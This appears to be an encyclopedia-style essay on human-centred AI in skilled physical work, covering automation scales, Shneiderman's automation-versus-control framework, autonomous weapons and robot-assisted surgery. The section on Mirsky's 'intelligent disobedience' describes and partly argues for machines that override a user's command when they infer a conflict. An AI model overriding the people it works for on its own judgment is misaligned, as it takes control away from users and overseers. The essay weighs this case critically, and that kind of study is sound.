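# Human-centred AI and the automation of skilled physical work

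## Automating movement, planning and decisions

Skilled physical work combines trained movement with judgement. A surgeon decides where to cut, a soldier decides whether to fire, and a warehouse driver decides where to put a pallet, and each then acts on the decision. Machines now do parts of each of these jobs, and some also plan the work and choose between plans. Human-centred AI (HCAI) is a design principle which holds that such automation should increase people's abilities and control, and should serve their values and rights.

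Automation means that a machine carries out a step that a person used to carry out. *Automation* (2003), a design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines it in almost the same way. Autonomy is a narrower term for the degree to which a machine selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. A robot arm that copies the motions of a surgeon's hand automates the handling of the instrument but has hardly any autonomy. Here, as in most of the engineering literature, saying that a machine chooses an action means only that its program, rather than a person, determines what happens.

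If a task can be divided between a person and a machine, the machine can take over the physical work without also taking over the decisions. Researchers who study how people work with machines have mostly treated tasks as divisible, though they have divided them in different ways.

### The parts of a task

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages, the division that later writers use most. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, lists the stages as gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A hospital can automate any of these without automating the rest. A scanner gathers images of a tumour, software can mark the tumour's edge, and a robotic arm can hold the knife, while the surgeon still decides where to cut. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of robotic surgery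 and the training of surgeons, still describes automation by these stages, and adds that any description should give the level of automation as well as the function.

The stages are separable but not independent. If the software marks the tumour's edge wrongly and the surgeon has no other view of it, the surgeon still makes the choice, but the software's error has largely determined it. We therefore cannot tell how much a person determines just from knowing that they make the choice.

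Medical engineers use a slightly different set of functions. In 2017 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, published *Medical electrical equipment*, guidance on medical machines with some autonomy. According to Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the guidance rates a machine on four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an earlier study in the journal *Ergonomics*, used nearly the same four, with monitoring first.

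Executing and selecting correspond to carrying out and choosing in the four-stage model. Monitoring includes much of that model's information gathering, and it continues while the machine acts. The main advantage is that generating options, which is essentially planning, is treated separately. Whoever lists the possible actions also determines which ones are left out, even if someone else makes the choice. This difference matters in practice for surgical robots. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* places a robot one level lower if it proposes several plans for the surgeon to choose from than if it picks the plan itself and asks for approval.

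The IEC guidance also lists reasons manufacturers want autonomy, including more consistent procedures, faster reactions, lower overall risk, and a change in the operator's role from hands-on work to supervision. But it notes that companies in the airline industry often added autonomy to control risk, and that the added autonomy was a major contributor to numerous fatal accidents. It advises care with the word "autonomous", because people commonly use it to mean a high degree of autonomy without specifying how high.

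### The ten-step scale

The best-known measure of how far automation has gone is older than either list. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. In teleoperation, a machine reproduces movements that a person makes at separate controls, near or far. Sheridan (1989) described it as an extension of human sensing and handling through artificial sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement). His list of present and future uses included surgery, warehousing and military operations.

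The 1978 report contained a ten-step scale from full human operation to full computer operation. Most later authors reproduce it in the wording of the 2000 paper, which is roughly as follows.

| Step | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses among the few and acts |
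| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes or leaves the suggestion, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once a person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person objects within a set time | Can veto it before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for a report | Learns what the computer passes on |
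| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Has no part |

The steps are very uneven. At step 5 the computer starts to act, but only with a person's consent. At step 6 it acts unless the person objects. From step 7 on, the person cannot prevent the action, and steps 7 to 10 differ mostly in what the person is told about it. The scale is also a poor measure of movement. A remote-controlled arm that copies every motion of its operator and gives no advice ranks at or near step 1, although the machine does all of the physical work at the far end.

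Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so that a design can be high on both. He objects to the scale's assumption that human operation and computer operation are opposite ends of one line, where every step towards automation reduces human control. He admits that he repeated this assumption in his own textbook. It also shaped the six levels that the US Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars.

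It is unclear how much the scale's inventors are to blame for this. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not, and that they never intended the scale to guide design. In a comment from 2000 that Shneiderman quotes, Sheridan said people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". A 2012 US Defense Science Board report found levels of autonomy attractive but unproductive as a basis for planning development. Shneiderman also criticises the four stages, arguing that full automation remains the underlying goal. This seems too harsh, because dividing automation into stages does not make full automation the target, and a designer can heavily automate information gathering while leaving the choice of action to a person.

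The assumption is correct for any single decision, because if the machine makes it, the person does not. It is mistaken when applied to a whole job, which involves many decisions.

### Decision authority and the loop

Decision authority is the right to choose what is done. A ship's captain has it even when someone else is steering. Human control, by contrast, is a person's power to set, change or stop what a machine does in time for it to matter. A person can have authority but very little control, as when a supervisor has every right to overrule a machine but only half a second in which to do so.

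Writers on human-centred automation usually claim that the human must have final authority over the machine. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that this depends on the context, citing people's limited capabilities and the link between authority and responsibility. These considerations can conflict. If a person is too slow to prevent a collision, insisting on human authority may lead to deaths, but it is hard to hold someone responsible for an outcome they had no authority to change.

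*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting a hospital robot's ability to sense, plan and execute separately from who sets its goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override it and who remains accountable. Two hospitals could own the same robot but assign every one of these roles differently, and a single label for autonomy would hide that.

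A person's role is often described by their position relative to the loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person *in* the loop approves each action. A person *on* the loop supervises and can intervene, and a person *out of* the loop does neither. The nearest equivalents on the ten-step scale are step 5 for in the loop, step 6 for on the loop, and steps 7 and above for out of the loop.

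The terms are common in debates about weapons. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch defined human-on-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Out-of-the-loop weapons do the same without human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC, 2013) point out that a US Department of Defense policy directive uses the term "autonomous weapon system" for weapons with a human supervisor as well as weapons without one. The term can therefore describe quite different amounts of human control.

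Human Rights Watch adds its own category, "fully autonomous", which includes on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. This correction is sensible because a person assigned to supervise a weapon may not have the time or information to intervene, and without both cannot make real use of the power to override it.

### A warehouse truck

The table sets out four ways of organising a task in which a warehouse truck takes a pallet from the loading dock and puts it on a shelf. Comparing them shows where a decision passes between person and machine.

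| Arrangement | Gathering and analysing information | Choosing the shelf | Choosing path and speed | Moving the truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver sits in the truck | Driver | Driver | Driver | Truck, as the driver works the controls |
| A driver works from a remote desk | Driver, through cameras | Driver | Driver | Truck, on the driver's signals |
| The truck steers itself to a shelf that a person names | Person for the shelf, truck for the path | Person | Truck | Truck |
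| The truck also chooses the shelf | Truck | Truck | Truck | Truck |

Even an ordinary forklift truck automates some work, since its motor and forks do lifting that people once did by hand. But it supplies only force, so the driver still has to look down the aisle, judge which shelf has room, pick one and work the levers.

Moving the driver to a remote desk makes the truck a teleoperated machine. The driver still makes the same decisions but may have less control over the truck, because they now see only what the cameras show, and a command to brake may arrive too late if the signal lags.

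Decisions first pass from a person to the machine when the truck steers itself. A person still names the shelf, but the truck chooses which aisle to take, how fast to go and when to stop for someone on foot. A wrong choice about when to stop can injure someone. Instructions leave gaps, so a machine that carries out an order without moment-by-moment direction has to make some smaller choices along the way.

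This truck therefore has no single place on the ten-step scale. It is at step 1 for choosing the shelf, because it gives no help, and at step 7 or above for choosing the path, because it acts without the person's approval. It is also a counterexample to the assumption that Shneiderman attacks. It is much more automated than the remote-controlled truck, yet the person has just as much control over where the pallet ends up and may now be able to direct ten trucks.

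In the last arrangement, the truck's software consults the stock records and picks the shelf, so it makes the decision a warehouse manager would care about most. People can still keep some control over that decision. The software might propose a shelf and wait for a clerk's approval, which keeps the clerk in the loop. It might display its choice and proceed unless the clerk presses a button, which puts the clerk on the loop, or it might proceed without involving the clerk. All three versions use the same wheels, motors and cameras, and automating the driving does not commit the manager to any one of them.

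People also choose the criteria the software uses to pick a shelf. For example, someone may decide that fast-selling goods should go near the dock, and that decision then determines thousands of placements that no one checks individually. For pallets, it matters little whether a rule set in advance is an adequate substitute for judging each case.

### Surgery and military force

Surgery is the main test case. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) notes that most of what people call robotic surgery is still remote manipulation entirely under the surgeon's control. Some machines, however, already carry out programmed steps on tissue while a clinician supervises. The second test case is military force. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets based on sensor processing rather than human input.

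Surgery and weapons are harder cases than the warehouse because the harm may be irreversible. A clerk can have a misplaced pallet moved the next morning, but cancelling an instruction cannot restore a severed nerve or bring back a person whom a weapon has killed by mistake. This is a reason to have someone check an action before it happens.

Time is often short as well, which is a reason against requiring human approval. Shneiderman observes that in medical care, financial management or legal advice there may be time to reflect on a computer's recommendation and consult colleagues. Life-critical machines often have to act quickly, and he counts pacemakers and defensive weapons among the devices that leave no time for human intervention. When an artery is bleeding or a missile is approaching, waiting for approval may defeat the purpose of the machine. Much then depends on which decisions a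 person can make beforehand, such as whether to perform the surgery or switch on the weapon.

The law imposes duties on surgeons and armed forces that do not arise in moving a pallet. A surgeon owes the patient a duty of care and ordinarily needs the patient's consent to the operation. Armed forces must distinguish combatants from civilians. Human Rights Watch stresses that international human rights law applies in peacetime and in war, so it also covers police use of autonomous weapons. These duties fall on people and institutions, and someone still has to answer for the decision if a machine makes it. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a 2026 review, predicts that responsibility may then spread across clinicians, hospitals, manufacturers and software developers.

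## The principle of human-centred AI

The idea that machines should suit the people who use them is older than the current interest in AI. Engineers had made it an international standard by the end of the 1990s, but that standard was mainly about making products usable and left open who should control those products.

### From human-centred design to human-centred AI

In human-centred design, designers study a product's future users, involve them in the work and test successive versions with them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out the method in *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems* (1999). One of its four principles concerned the allocation of function, the choice of which parts of a job to give to people and which to technology. ISO asked designers to compare the two on reliability, speed, accuracy, strength and flexibility, and to consider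 cost and the users' well-being. It warned them against automating everything they could and leaving people the rest, because the human part should form "a meaningful set of tasks".

ISO 9241-210 replaced this standard in 2010. The current version is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. Under its six principles, designers should understand the users, their tasks and their surroundings, involve users throughout, let users' evaluations drive the design, repeat the process as they learn, consider the whole experience of use, and draw on several disciplines. Allocation of function is no longer a principle of its own. ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never operate it, such as a patient on an operating table.

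The six principles govern how designers work but place few limits on what they build. None requires that people keep control of the machine or keep their jobs. A team could follow all six while developing a driverless train, if it consulted passengers and staff and tested the train with them.

In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman asked designers to make products that combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. His concern with control is much older. In *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls a series of public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew a user's interests, while he wanted software that users could understand and direct.

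### Two axes and four quadrants

Shneiderman's framework replaces the single line of the ten-step scale with a chart that has automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical axis. A design can be high on both, low on both, or high on only one.

His most detailed example is patient-controlled analgesia, in which patients recovering from surgery or suffering from severe cancer use a pump to give themselves pain medication. He describes a version of the device for each quadrant.

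| Quadrant | Other examples | Pain-relief design |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation, low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | A drip bag regularly delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
| High automation, low human control | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers | A machine picks the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| Low automation, high human control | Cycling, playing the piano, baking | The patient squeezes a trigger to control the medication, within fixed safety limits |
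| High automation, high human control | Phone cameras, lifts | The patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, software picks a safe dose, and hospital staff monitor the pumps |

The drip bag delivers the same amount whether the patient is in agony or asleep. Sensors let a machine vary the dose, but they do not measure the most important thing, which is how much pain the patient feels. The trigger solves this by letting the patient, the only person who knows, decide when to take a dose. It also creates a risk of overdose, which the pump limits by locking for six to ten minutes after each dose and capping the total dose over one to four hours.

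In the last design, the patient still decides when to ask for relief, but software adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease. The patient can also find out why the pump limits the medication. Staff in a control centre watch hundreds of pumps, deal with power failures, review the records and collect data for the next model.

This may not give the patient more control than the simple trigger did, or even as much. Software now sets the size of the dose, which the patient used to influence directly. The hospital has clearly gained control, since its staff can monitor every pump and correct problems. The chart has only one axis for human control, so it cannot show control passing from one person to another.

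Shneiderman thinks some machines belong outside the top right quadrant. He marks a region for rapid action within the quadrant of high automation and low control. An airbag has to inflate before a driver could approve it, so its makers must rely on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of airbags in use. He marks another region, for human mastery, in the quadrant of low automation and high control. People ride bicycles and play the piano partly for the satisfaction of doing it themselves, so a piano that played itself would defeat the purpose, although software might help with practice.

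He thinks high levels of both are most valuable for complex and poorly understood tasks in varying conditions. As conditions become more standardised, he expects computers to take over more control, as they have with lifts, which only travel in shafts. Surgery mostly fits his description of a complex task because no two bodies are quite alike, but some steps of an operation are much more uniform than others.

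### Excessive automation and excessive control

The framework has a danger zone at the extreme of each axis. The main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (Taylor, 2022), a review of Shneiderman's book on the subject, summarises the aircraft's two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft had software to prevent stalls, in which a wing loses lift because the nose is too high. A faulty sensor gave the software wrong information, and it kept pushing the nose down while the pilots, who did not know how to override it, tried to pull up.

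Shneiderman traces the disaster to the designers' belief that the system could not fail. The software depended on a single sensor. The user manual did not mention the software, and Boeing did not train pilots to switch it off.

"Excessive automation" is a slightly misleading name for this. An ordinary autopilot does far more than the 737 MAX's stall-prevention software did, and can fly an aircraft for hours, but pilots know it is there and how to disengage it. The stall-prevention software automated fairly little, but it was deadly because the pilots had almost no control over it. This supports measuring control separately from automation.

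The opposite danger is that people have so much control that they can make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman argues that we should treat such mistakes as failures of design and recommends interlocks, which block an action unless a condition is met. On some aircraft, pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. Other interlocks keep train drivers from speeding through curves or drunk drivers from starting their cars.

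An interlock reduces the operator's control by preventing an action. This loss matters little if the operator would almost never have a good reason to take that action. An interlock is harder to justify when unusual cases come up often and the designer cannot foresee them, as in much of surgery.

### Interface rules and the three layers

To give people control over highly automated machines, Shneiderman proposes a set of interface rules that he calls the Prometheus Principles, after the Greek god who gave people fire:

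- Interfaces are consistent, so that users can form, express and revise their intentions.
- Users can continuously see the objects and actions that matter to them.
- Actions are rapid, incremental and reversible.
- Users get informative feedback on every action.
- Progress indicators show the current status.
- Completion reports confirm that the machine has finished.

A lift follows most of these. The passenger presses a button, which lights up to confirm the request. A display shows which floor the lift has reached, and a tone sounds and the doors open when it arrives. Passengers do not need to understand the algorithm that coordinates several lifts, because they can tell whether the lift is doing what they asked. Firefighters have a separate override.

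The rule that actions should be reversible is hard to follow in surgery and war. A surgeon can work in small steps and look at the tissue after each one, but cannot undo a cut. Shneiderman accepts that the rules involve trade-offs, and wants designers to consider how serious and how reversible a mistake would be. When an action is irreversible, a clear display of what the machine is about to do is much more useful than feedback afterwards.

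A good interface cannot compensate for a bad sensor or a careless manufacturer. Shneiderman therefore surrounds the machine with three layers of human organisation.

**Reliable engineering.** Technical teams test systems against accepted benchmarks, check the data for bias, and keep audit trails (detailed records of what a system did). The essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* proposes putting the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot.

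**Safety culture.** Managers commit themselves publicly to safety, invite staff to report problems, and review failures and near misses.

**Independent oversight.** Regulators, certifying bodies, auditors and insurers examine the work from outside. He finds a national safety board for algorithms appealing but thinks it more realistic to strengthen the agencies that already investigate accidents in each industry.

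The layers matter most for devices in the rapid-action region. Nobody can intervene while an airbag inflates, so people have to control it beforehand, through design and testing, and afterwards, through investigation and redesign. This gives them considerable control over the product as a whole but does not help a driver whose airbag fails. The layers can also fail. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Shneiderman lists among the bodies that provide oversight, had certified the 737 MAX. Taylor also objects that the approach takes engineers, designers, policymakers, business leaders and a lot of time, which many organisations do not have.

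### Benefit, control and replacement

Definitions of "human-centred AI" vary, and Guest (2025) compares several in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* Researchers at IBM want systems that preserve human control, deliver equitable outcomes and amplify human abilities rather than displace them. A European Union document puts human values, dignity and fundamental rights at the centre. The computer scientist Yvonne Rogers wants AI to enhance people's capacities and experiences instead of replacing them. According to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI stresses that the benefits should be broadly shared.

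These definitions combine the claims that people should benefit from AI, that people should control it, and that it should not replace them. Shneiderman usually makes all three together, promising technologies that empower people "rather than replace them" and ensure human control. But the claims are separate, as some of his own examples show. An airbag benefits passengers without giving them any control over when it inflates, and it replaces nobody. An automatic lift benefits its passengers and lets them choose the floor, but as he mentions in passing, it replaced the human operator.

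One can also accept the first claim and reject the other two. Suppose a robot performed some operation with fewer deaths than any surgeon, and its results got worse whenever a surgeon intervened. Someone who cared only about patients would want the robot to operate alone, and could reasonably call this human-centred. Conversely, a profession could keep its control and its jobs in a way that harmed its clients.

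The claims are also often about different people. In an operating theatre, the patient is supposed to benefit, the surgeon has control, and the surgeon and other staff might be replaced. Referring to them all as "the human" makes it easy to overlook conflicts between these people. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* (2025) similarly finds that prominent works in the field tend to treat the human as universal and individual. Drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, it argues that they neglect the political side of human life. Whether a hospital should buy a robot that suits its patients but not its nurses is partly a political question that interface design cannot settle.

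Guest goes further and argues that AI is necessarily human-centred. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to do human cognitive work, so even an abacus could qualify. This definition is too broad to be much use to an engineer, but Guest also draws a helpful distinction between replacement, which is neutral, enhancement, which is beneficial, and displacement, which is harmful. A calculator does no harm when it takes over addition from an adult who can already add, but when a child who has not learned to add uses it, it prevents the child from learning. We therefore cannot tell from the machine alone whether replacing a human activity is harmful.

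### Whether the axes are independent

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of theories of collaboration between people and AI, describes Shneiderman's axes as independent. This is true in the sense that machines exist in all four quadrants, but designers often cannot increase automation without affecting human control.

The phone camera is the best case for treating automation and human control as independent. Software sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture and chooses the moment. Users lose some control over the aperture but gain control over the picture, and they can tap the screen to correct the focus. This works because the designers automated the parts that users care about least. *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* (2026), which applies Shneiderman's framework to dictionary-making, concludes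 more generally that designers should set the balance between automation and control for each subtask, not for the task as a whole.

But automating one part of a job can make the person worse at the rest. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes that greater autonomy can leave operators less aware of the situation and less able to intervene when control returns to them. Shneiderman himself lists lost skills and lapses of vigilance among the difficult questions that remain. So more automation can reduce human control even if designers keep every button and display.

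Some systems are also valuable in large part because they act without waiting for people. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), on military robots, calls it seemingly paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit what they can do in order to meet requirements for human control. It defines such control as direct oversight of a system's actions with the power to intervene. Control in this sense does conflict with autonomy, because every pause for approval slows the system. The conflict is weaker if control includes deciding in advance where and when the robot may operate.

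Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as a combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. Understanding and intervention depend on the person as well as the machine, so we cannot place a machine on the control axis without knowing who will operate it and whether they will have the time and skill to intervene.

Liu and Xu also want human control to depend on risk. AI may decide routine matters alone, but in high-risk operations, such as controlling surgical robots and deploying autonomous weapons, it should only support a human who makes the final decision. Shneiderman's rapid-action region is a problem for this rule, because some of the riskiest devices leave no time for a decision. It is also a problem for Shneiderman, who places defensive weapons in that region, where human control is low, in his 2020 paper but argues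 in his 2021 essay that no weapons system should be fully autonomous. These positions are compatible only if people can control a weapon largely through decisions they make before it fires.

### The surgical robot as a test

Shneiderman cites surgical robots as automation that gives people finer control, because they let surgeons make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach organs. Taylor, a roboticist who designs systems for hospitals, uses the da Vinci, a surgeon-operated robot for minimally invasive surgery, as an example of high human control and *low* automation. They agree about the control but seem to disagree about whether this kind of machine is highly automated.

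The disagreement comes from the word "automation". The robot is highly automated in that it handles the instruments, but it has hardly any autonomy, which appears to be what Taylor means by low automation. Shneiderman's chart doesn't distinguish the two, and he often writes "automation/autonomy" as though it were one quantity.

Land mines raise the same difficulty in reverse. He rates them low on automation, presumably because they are simple devices, yet once a soldier has laid a mine, nobody chooses when it explodes or whom it kills.

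The surgical robot is weaker evidence for the framework once the two notions are separated. Even critics of the framework could accept what it shows, that a machine can take over a lot of physical work while a person keeps control, but it does not show that a person can keep a high level of control over a machine that selects its own actions. Showing that would require a robot that, for example, placed stitches by itself while the surgeon could follow what it was doing and redirect it in time.

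### Attempts to measure control

Shneiderman ends his paper by calling for objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to diverse tasks. Without them, people place machines on the chart largely by impression. For example, he cites spell checking as automation that designers have carefully arranged to preserve the user's control, while *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* rates a word processor with a spell-checker as low on both axes.

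The simplest measure would be to ask operators whether they feel in control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested how such feelings relate to behaviour in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The car drove at a fixed speed and mostly steered itself as it overtook other vehicles. In every automated trial, it failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, whom it would hit unless the driver intervened.

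In one mode, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together throughout. In the other, the automation gave the driver full control when the driver applied enough force, and resumed steering after the driver let go. Drivers reacted faster when they shared the wheel. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, responsible and understood by the car.

George and colleagues expected that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. Complacency is a doubtful explanation, since drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster in the shared mode. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. The data supported only one of 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour: drivers felt less understood by the car when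 their steering conflicted with it. Any sense of being understood was an illusion, because the car followed a recorded path and could not adapt to the driver.

The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and from one university community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. Still, the study is a good reason not to rely on operators' reports alone, because a surgeon or drone pilot who feels in control may be reacting too late.

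Another approach is to score the conditions that make control possible. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted score for a state that deploys such a weapon. With its illustrative weights, a plain weighted sum would be

$$C = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A$$

where $U$ is how well the state understands the system, $P$ how well it can predict its actions, $O$ its ability to override them, $T$ the time it has to intervene, and $A$ its ability to audit decisions afterwards. There is no published study from which to take the weights.

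A bigger problem with any such sum is that a high value for one term can offset a low value for another. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a system that leaves no time to intervene can still score 0.9, although nobody could use the override. It would be better to multiply the override term by the time term, or to use the lowest term as the score. A measure for surgical robots would also need to prevent this offsetting, since a surgeon has to notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs.

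### Tools and teammates

Shneiderman also objects, for two main reasons, to calling computers teammates, partners or collaborators. First, computers differ from people, so designers who imitate a colleague may neglect what computers do best, such as searching large amounts of information or moving with great force. Second, people remain responsible for the results, so they have to be able to anticipate what the machine will do. His slogan in the Issues in Science and Technology essay is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop". He prefers the terms "supertools" and "active appliances", and gives remotely operated drones and surgical devices as models for the future.

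Taylor replies that robots can sometimes perform physical tasks that people cannot. The da Vinci, for example, works through small incisions in places a surgeon could hardly reach with traditional techniques. This is true, but it does not make the robot a teammate, since a crane also lifts what no person can and is plainly a tool.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, offers a more serious challenge. Mirsky argues that a good teammate should sometimes refuse an order, and takes guide dogs as the model. A guide dog learns to disobey a command to walk forward when a car is approaching. A machine that did the same would go through five steps:

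1. It holds a standing objective, such as keeping its user safe.
2. It interprets what the user wants at the moment.
3. It infers how the user plans to achieve this.
4. It checks whether the plan is consistent with both objectives.
5. If there is a conflict, it suggests an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

One of Mirsky's examples is a surgical robot that pauses if it detects unexpected bleeding while a human operator is stitching. Mirsky is cautious about such uses because surgery lacks clear rules and quick feedback, which makes a high degree of disobedience riskier there than in navigation. She recommends starting with fully cooperative settings and clearly defined limits, and argues that human designers should keep ultimate control over the machine's behaviour.

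Shneiderman's and Mirsky's positions are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Shneiderman approves of an interlock that blocks reverse thrust in mid-air, and this interlock also refuses an order, as Mirsky's machine does. But the interlock applies a fixed condition, which a pilot can learn in advance. Mirsky's machine has to infer what the person is trying to do. This makes it useful in situations that no designer foresaw, but the person may not know when it will refuse, and Shneiderman's argument about responsibility requires that people can anticipate what a machine will do.

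Research on AI "teammates" has not yet settled the matter, partly because much of it is not about teammates. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) cites a review of 53 experiments in which nearly half of the literature studied what the reviewers called assistants, where the user always initiates the action. Shneiderman could call most of these assistants tools. In a case study of a workplace system that issues warnings, *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) considers giving the AI a fuller role in the team, in which it would join meetings, defend its warnings and perhaps arrange the repairs. The paper predicts that this would save managers work but increase the risk that they lose control.

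In skilled physical work, who can overrule whom, and how quickly, matters more than whether the machine is called a tool or a teammate. Mirsky's pausing robot might save a patient if the surgeon has missed the bleeding. But surgeons also use stitches to stop bleeding, and pausing then could be the most dangerous thing the robot could do. The designers' control would not help at that point, because they set the threshold for a pause months earlier. The surgeon would need to see at once why the robot had stopped and be able to make it continue.

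## Robot-assisted surgery with the surgeon at the controls

Most surgical robots in hospitals today do not interpret the operation, so unlike Mirsky's imagined robot, they do not detect bleeding and pause. The best known is the da Vinci, from the American company Intuitive Surgical. A surgeon sits at a console, usually in the same room as the patient, and moves two handles. Robotic arms reproduce the movements inside the patient's body.

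The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these machines as medical devices. According to the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, such a device is "not actually a robot", since it can operate on a patient only while a person directly controls it. The FDA seems to reserve the word "robot" for autonomous machines, and the da Vinci has hardly any autonomy.

### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument

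The operation begins by hand. Surgeons make a few small cuts and put a tube, called a port, through each one. Staff then bring the robot to the table, and its arms hold a camera and several long, thin instruments that pass through the ports. An assistant and a nurse stay beside the patient to change instruments, suck away blood and hold tissue aside. From then on, each movement goes through the same cycle:

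1. Two lenses in the camera film the inside of the body from slightly different angles. The console shows each eye its own picture, which gives the surgeon a sense of depth.
2. The surgeon moves the handles, and sensors measure the position and angle of both hands.
3. Software scales the movement down. At a setting of three to one, the surgeon moves a hand three centimetres to move the instrument one centimetre.
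4. Software filters out tremor. Hands tremble roughly ten times a second, much faster than anyone moves them deliberately, so the software can remove the fast part of the signal and keep the slow part.
5. The computer calculates how each joint of the arm has to turn, and motors turn the joints. The tip of the instrument bends like a wrist, which ordinary keyhole instruments cannot do.
6. The surgeon sees the result and adjusts the next movement.

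The camera image has to arrive quickly for the surgeon to control the instruments well. Intuitive's *Problem Solver* puts the time from light reaching the camera to the image reaching the surgeon at under 16 milliseconds. The arms' mechanical structure also makes each instrument pivot where it enters the body, so the surgeon can swing the tip around without tearing the patient's skin and muscle.

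Touch is the weakest part of the feedback surgeons get from the robot. For most of the da Vinci's history, surgeons felt almost nothing of the tissue through the handles and judged how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. The da Vinci 5, which the FDA cleared in 2024, can use instruments with force sensors, and its handles push back against the surgeon's hands. This gives surgeons more information but also makes them depend on the sensor. If the sensor reads too low, a surgeon may pull too hard, even while making every decision.

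The robot stops following the surgeon under some fixed conditions. On the clinical da Vinci, a sensor detects whether the surgeon's head is against the viewer. According to the documentation for the dVRK, a research kit based on da Vinci hardware, the system by default does not allow teleoperation if the user is not looking at the video. Shneiderman recommends interlocks of this sort. This one stops a surgeon who turns to speak to a nurse from moving a blade without seeing it, and a surgeon would almost never have a good reason to override it.

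Anyone on the team can press a red emergency stop button. According to Intuitive Surgical's manual for one da Vinci model, the instruments and camera then stay in their last commanded position. Closed grips remain closed, although they may hold less firmly. Pressing the button triggers a fault that the team can clear on the touchscreen. Other faults require a restart, which temporarily leaves the console without a picture.

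Holding still is a sensible default, because a machine that withdrew its instruments would have to choose a path out through the tissue. But it is not always safe. If an instrument is holding a bleeding vessel closed and its grip weakens, someone at the table has to act at once.

The table shows how the work and the decisions divide.

| Part of the operation | What the machine does | What people decide |
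|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Holds the arms where staff put them | Whether to operate, and where to place the ports |
| Viewing | Films and displays the tissue | Where to point the camera, and what the picture shows |
| Cutting and stitching | Copies, scales and steadies the hand movements | Where, how far and how fast to move |
| Surgeon looks away | Stops following the handles | When to resume |
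| Fault or emergency stop | Holds the instruments still | Whether to recover, restart or finish another way |

The robot automates most of the physical handling of the instruments but none of the surgical choices. Engineers decided some things in advance, such as what counts as tremor and what the arms do after a fault, but these decisions concern how the robot carries out the surgeon's commands, and surgeons can learn them before operating.

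### Trials against keyhole and open surgery

The robot seemed likely to help with rectal cancer surgery. The rectum lies deep in the pelvis, where straight keyhole instruments have little room, and the surgeon has to remove the tumour with the fat around it while sparing the nerves to the bladder and sexual organs. If a keyhole operation becomes too difficult, the surgeon converts to open surgery through a large cut. According to *Essential Updates 2024–2026*, a review of colorectal surgery, researchers saw conversion as the most direct measure of whether the robot's jointed instruments, steady view and tremor filter overcame these difficulties.

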